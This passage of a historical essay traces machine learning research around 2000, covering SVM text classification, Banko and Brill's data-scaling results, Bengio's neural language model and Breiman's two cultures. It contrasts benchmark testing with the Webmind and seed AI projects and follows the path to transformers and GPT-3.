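Text seemed a harder case for statistical learning because every distinct word can be a feature. In *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* (1998), Joachims compared SVMs with four established methods on two public collections. One contained Reuters news stories in 90 categories, with 9,603 for training and 3,299 for testing. The other contained medical abstracts in 23 disease categories, with 10,000 each for training and testing.

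Earlier methods usually kept only the most informative words, to avoid fitting accidents in the data. Joachims tested whether the other words were useless. He ranked the words in the Reuters stories by how informative they were about one category, then trained a simple classifier on only the lowest-ranked ones. It still did much better than chance. A good classifier should therefore combine thousands of weakly informative words, and SVMs could do this because their protection against overfitting comes from the margin.

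He scored each method by its break-even point. Precision is the share of the selected documents that belong in a category, and recall is the share of the documents in that category that the program selects. A stricter program usually gains precision and loses recall, and the break-even point is where the two are equal. On the medical abstracts, the scores were:

| Method | Break-even point |
|---|---|
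| SVM | 66.0 |
| Nearest neighbors | 59.1 |
| Naive Bayes (treats each word as separate evidence) | 57.0 |
| Rocchio (compares a document with a weighted average for the category) | 56.6 |
| Decision tree | 50.0 |

On the Reuters stories, the SVM scored 86.4. It did better than nearest neighbors in 63 of the 90 categories and tied in 19. Joachims favored the older methods in the comparison by trying several settings for each and reporting whichever did best on the test set. He chose the SVM's settings by a rule based on Vapnik's theory, without looking at the test results. His results explain why SVMs became popular for text, but he did not include a neural network, so they don't show how one would have done.

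These scores were easy to check, unlike the accuracy Goertzel claimed for Webmind's classifier, because anyone could run another program on the same stories with the same split.

### A billion words

Most of these comparisons treated the amount of data as fixed. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) tested how much existing methods would improve with far more text. They worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker, and they tried this before inventing new algorithms or features.

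Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than", when the word is hidden in a sentence. Nobody has to label the training examples by hand, because in well-edited text the correct answer is the word the writer used. They collected a billion words from news, science, literature and government transcripts, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They trained four simple learners, one of them a perceptron, on increasingly large portions of the text, and tested them on *Wall Street Journal* articles kept out of the training text.

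Each tenfold increase in text brought a roughly equal gain in accuracy, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words. For "then" and "than", it rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion. For the harder pair "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

The best method also depended on the amount of data. With very little text, letting three learners vote gave better results than any one of them. Beyond a million words, voting helped little, and with the largest amounts it did worse than the best single learner. Banko and Brill doubted that conclusions from small collections of text would hold for large ones. They advised researchers to spend less time comparing methods on a million words and more time collecting data.

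Banko and Brill also tried to benefit from more text without being given the correct answers. Ten classifiers labeled new text, and whenever all ten agreed, their answer was used as a training example. For "among" and "between" this raised accuracy to 83.4% at ten million words, after which it slowly fell because the classifiers were being trained on their own errors. Large amounts of text were therefore most useful where the text itself contained the right answer. All text contains the right answers for predicting the next word, but Banko and Brill did not draw this conclusion, and their learners could not have made much use of it.

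### Words as lists of numbers

The network that Bengio and colleagues presented in 2000 predicted the next word. Like the builders of HAL, they faced the problem that most word sequences never occur in the training text. They gave each word a list of numbers and used backpropagation to adjust those lists along with the network's other weights. Words used in similar ways end up with similar lists. A network trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" can then give a reasonable probability to "A dog was running in a room", even if that sentence was not in its training text.

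To make a prediction, the network looked up the lists for the last few words, passed them through a layer of middle units, and computed a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The standard measure of such a model is its perplexity on text it has not seen. If the model gives the *N* words that actually occur the probabilities *P*₁ to *P_N*, its perplexity is

(1 / (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P_N*))^(1/*N*)

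For two words with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/100, this is the square root of 400, or 20. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. A lower number is better.

Bengio and colleagues reported in 2000 that the network was much better than a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous two. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, a longer account under the same title, compared it with the best counting methods of the time. They used the Brown corpus, a varied collection of American English, and news from the Associated Press:

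| Corpus | Words for training | Best counting model | Network averaged with a trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 800,000 | 312 | 252 |
| Associated Press | 14 million | 117 | 109 |

This was a clear success, but the second row gave reason to doubt that the method would scale. The counting model's perplexity was 24% higher than the network's on the small corpus, but only 7% higher on the large one. The comparison is rough because the two corpora are different kinds of text. Still, a reader in 2003 could reasonably have guessed that counting would catch up with enough data. The network was also very slow to train. Five passes through the Associated Press text took 40 processors about three weeks, whereas a program can count sequences in a single pass.

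### Prediction and explanation

The methods that did well on such tests were often hard to understand, and statisticians disagreed about whether that mattered. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, described two cultures in his profession. Those in the data modeling culture assume that nature produced the data by a fairly simple process, such as a straight line plus random noise, then estimate its parameters and interpret them. Those in the algorithmic modeling culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture. He thought this had led them to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions, because they drew lessons from models that might fit the world badly.

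One of Breiman's examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 measurements for each. In predicting which patients would survive, logistic regression, a standard data model, was wrong for 17.4% of those left out of the fitting. Breiman's own method, the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong for 12.3%. Nobody can read a forest of many trees as an explanation, so he shuffled the values of one measurement at a time among the patients and recorded how much the error increased. This identified different measurements from those the regression had picked out. He concluded that a more accurate model gives better information about the world, even if people have to get that information indirectly.

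He also warned that simple models may be less informative than they look. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and many of these sets may predict almost equally well. Each would lead to a different conclusion about which variables matter.

The published replies were mixed. Bradley Efron, a leading statistician at Stanford, thought the article looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". David Cox, whose own methods are standard in medical research, pointed out that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in which the data were collected, and that understanding the process helps in such cases. Cox's point is a good one, because a model with a low error on held-out patients from one hospital may still predict poorly for next year's patients at another.

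The dispute resembles Yudkowsky's objection to neural networks, since he too distrusted a method that worked without anyone understanding why. But his reasons came from engineering, and the models he wanted to understand were parts of a mind rather than summaries of data. Breiman was willing to start with an opaque model that worked and study it afterwards, as interpretability researchers now do with language models. By 2001 most machine learning researchers had made the same choice, though most statisticians had not.

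### Held-out error or a complete mind

Researchers who trained classifiers and people who designed minds had very different ideas of what counts as progress:

| | Machine learning research | Seed AI and Webmind |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of success | Few errors on examples kept out of training | A complete mind that works |
| How parameters get their values | A procedure finds the weights, and people choose a few settings by trial on separate data | Programmers write the first version of seed AI by hand and tune Webmind module by module |
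| Use of data | Shared collections with known answers | Teaching, simulated worlds, and in Webmind's case text and market prices |
| Scope | One task at a time | Problems of any kind |

The second row had the largest practical consequences. Backpropagation set the 60,000 weights of LeNet-5 in two or three days on one 200 MHz processor, while the staff of Webmind Inc. could not find good values for a few hundred settings. The comparison is a little unfair because reading digits is a far easier task than thinking. But a team that can adjust its whole system in days can also quickly learn whether a change helped.

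The best-known complaint about the mainstream is based on the last row. Goertzel wrote in 2001 that most AI research addressed only "narrowly defined subproblems" rather than building a real AI. In their later collection, Goertzel and Pennachin used "narrow AI" for this work on programs for particular tasks, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars, and complained of its "overwhelming dominance". They opened their preface with an interview from 2000 in which Minsky said that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

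This description was accurate. None of the programs described above could do another's task, and Joachims did not expect his text classifier to learn to read digits. On the 2000 submission form for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), authors gave their type of evaluation and chose a task domain from a list that included speech processing, text classification, vision and game playing. The list had an entry for "other" but none for general intelligence.

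Goertzel blamed weak hardware rather than a lack of ambition. He argued that researchers had each studied one aspect of the mind because their computers couldn't support a whole one, and that over the decades their theories had come to fit those limits. Unable to build a network with a billion neurons, they had proposed that one with 10,000 could do something mind-like. The diagnosis was perceptive, but it left open whether to combine the separate aspects in one design or wait for computers that could run the billion-neuron network. Goertzel thought computers were now just powerful enough to combine them, and he did not seriously consider waiting.

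A machine learning researcher would probably have answered that nobody can rank untested designs. Many AI architectures have sounded convincing on paper. If neither Webmind nor seed AI runs well enough to be tested, the better writer is likely to win an argument about which plan is better. Joachims's SVM may have been narrow, but anyone could check that it beat four other methods. Goertzel partly accepted this point, writing that only a complete, working AI system would really convince a skeptic.

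The designers could reasonably reply that an unfinished mind may be worse than a specialized program at every task, because its parts are supposed to help one another and some are missing. Researchers who judge everything by narrow tests would reject such a design even if it was sound. But those tests can't distinguish a sound design from an unsound one until somebody finishes it. The designers needed a test on which a half-built mind should already have an advantage, such as learning a new task from little data after learning several others. Neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel's team reported results on a test of that kind.

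Mainstream tests also had faults. A method could score well on a fixed collection partly because of features peculiar to that collection, and the risk grew as hundreds of people tried their ideas on the same 10,000 test images. Banko and Brill had shown that the ranking of methods could also depend on the amount of training data, which was an arbitrary choice. Testing on held-out data protects researchers from overestimating a method, but only on the task and data tested.

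### What people could have foreseen

Some of what happened later was predictable around 2000. LeCun's group found that LeNet-5 improved as they trained it on 15,000, 30,000 and then 60,000 images. They wrote in 1998 that as databases grew, neural networks would have a growing advantage in speed and memory over methods that store their training examples. Banko and Brill showed that results kept improving with much more text than most people had tried, and noted that hundreds of billions of words were already online.

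Limited computing power was the obstacle. Bengio and colleagues made five passes through 14 million words, or 70 million words in total, in three weeks on 40 processors. At that speed, one pass through Banko and Brill's billion words would have taken about ten months, and one pass through 100 billion words would have taken more than eighty years.

But Simard and colleagues estimated that hardware had become about 30 times faster (1.5 orders of magnitude) in eight years. If that rate continued for another 24 years, until roughly 2026, eighty years of computation would shrink to about a day. Anyone who trusted the trend could have predicted that training a network on much of the internet's text would become practical within a working lifetime.

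It was much harder to foresee that this would be worth doing. A fall in perplexity from 117 to 109 gave no reason to expect that a model with a much lower perplexity could write programs or explain a legal judgment. According to the theory of the time, a model with many more weights than it seemed to need should also have fitted the noise in its examples and failed on new ones. LeCun's group admitted that it was "somewhat of a mystery" why their larger networks did not do this. Theory could explain how SVMs avoided the problem, so preferring them in 2000 was a sound decision for someone with a few thousand examples and an ordinary computer.

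A well-informed person in those years could therefore have expected neural networks to return for vision and speech, where they were already competitive. Expecting one network trained on text to become a general AI would have gone far beyond the evidence. Yudkowsky and Goertzel made a common mistake in not expecting it, but they were unusually sure that it would not happen.

### From digits to general models

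The return of neural networks began with the same digits. According to LeCun and colleagues' list of results, a network with five middle layers and no convolution reached an error rate of 0.35% in 2010. It was trained on graphics chips with distorted images like those Simard and colleagues had used. In 2012 a committee of 35 convolutional networks reached 0.23%. Graphics chips perform the same operation on many numbers at once, like the Cray that Goertzel had tried and rejected, and companies were already making them in large quantities for video games.

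The result that changed most people's minds also came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network in a contest to recognize a thousand kinds of objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The network was recognizably a descendant of LeNet-5, but it had about 60 million weights, a thousand times as many, and was trained on 1.2 million images. Within a few years, networks had replaced SVMs in most research on vision and speech, and the bias at conferences had reversed. In AI manuscripts from the decade to 2017, terms related to neural networks were associated with acceptance, and terms related to logic and symbolic processing with rejection.

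Progress in language followed a few years later. Researchers kept Bengio's idea of representing each word as a learned list of numbers, but replaced the short window of preceding words. Recurrent networks could in principle carry information from any earlier point in a text, but in practice they lost much of it. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, uses all the earlier words directly and can process the words of a training text in parallel, which makes good use of graphics chips.

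In 2020 a group at OpenAI found that the prediction error of neural language models fell smoothly as the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power increased over many orders of magnitude. Banko and Brill had drawn similar curves for the task of choosing between "then" and "than". The fear that counting word sequences would come to match neural networks turned out to be wrong, because a network can grow along with its data, while a table of counts gains very little from longer sequences.

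In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. Its only training objective was to raise the probability of the next word, the same objective Bengio and colleagues had given their network in 2000. Given a few examples in its input, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without separate training for any of these tasks. The general models of 2026 descend from this line of work but have had much more training, including practice at solving problems and using tools.
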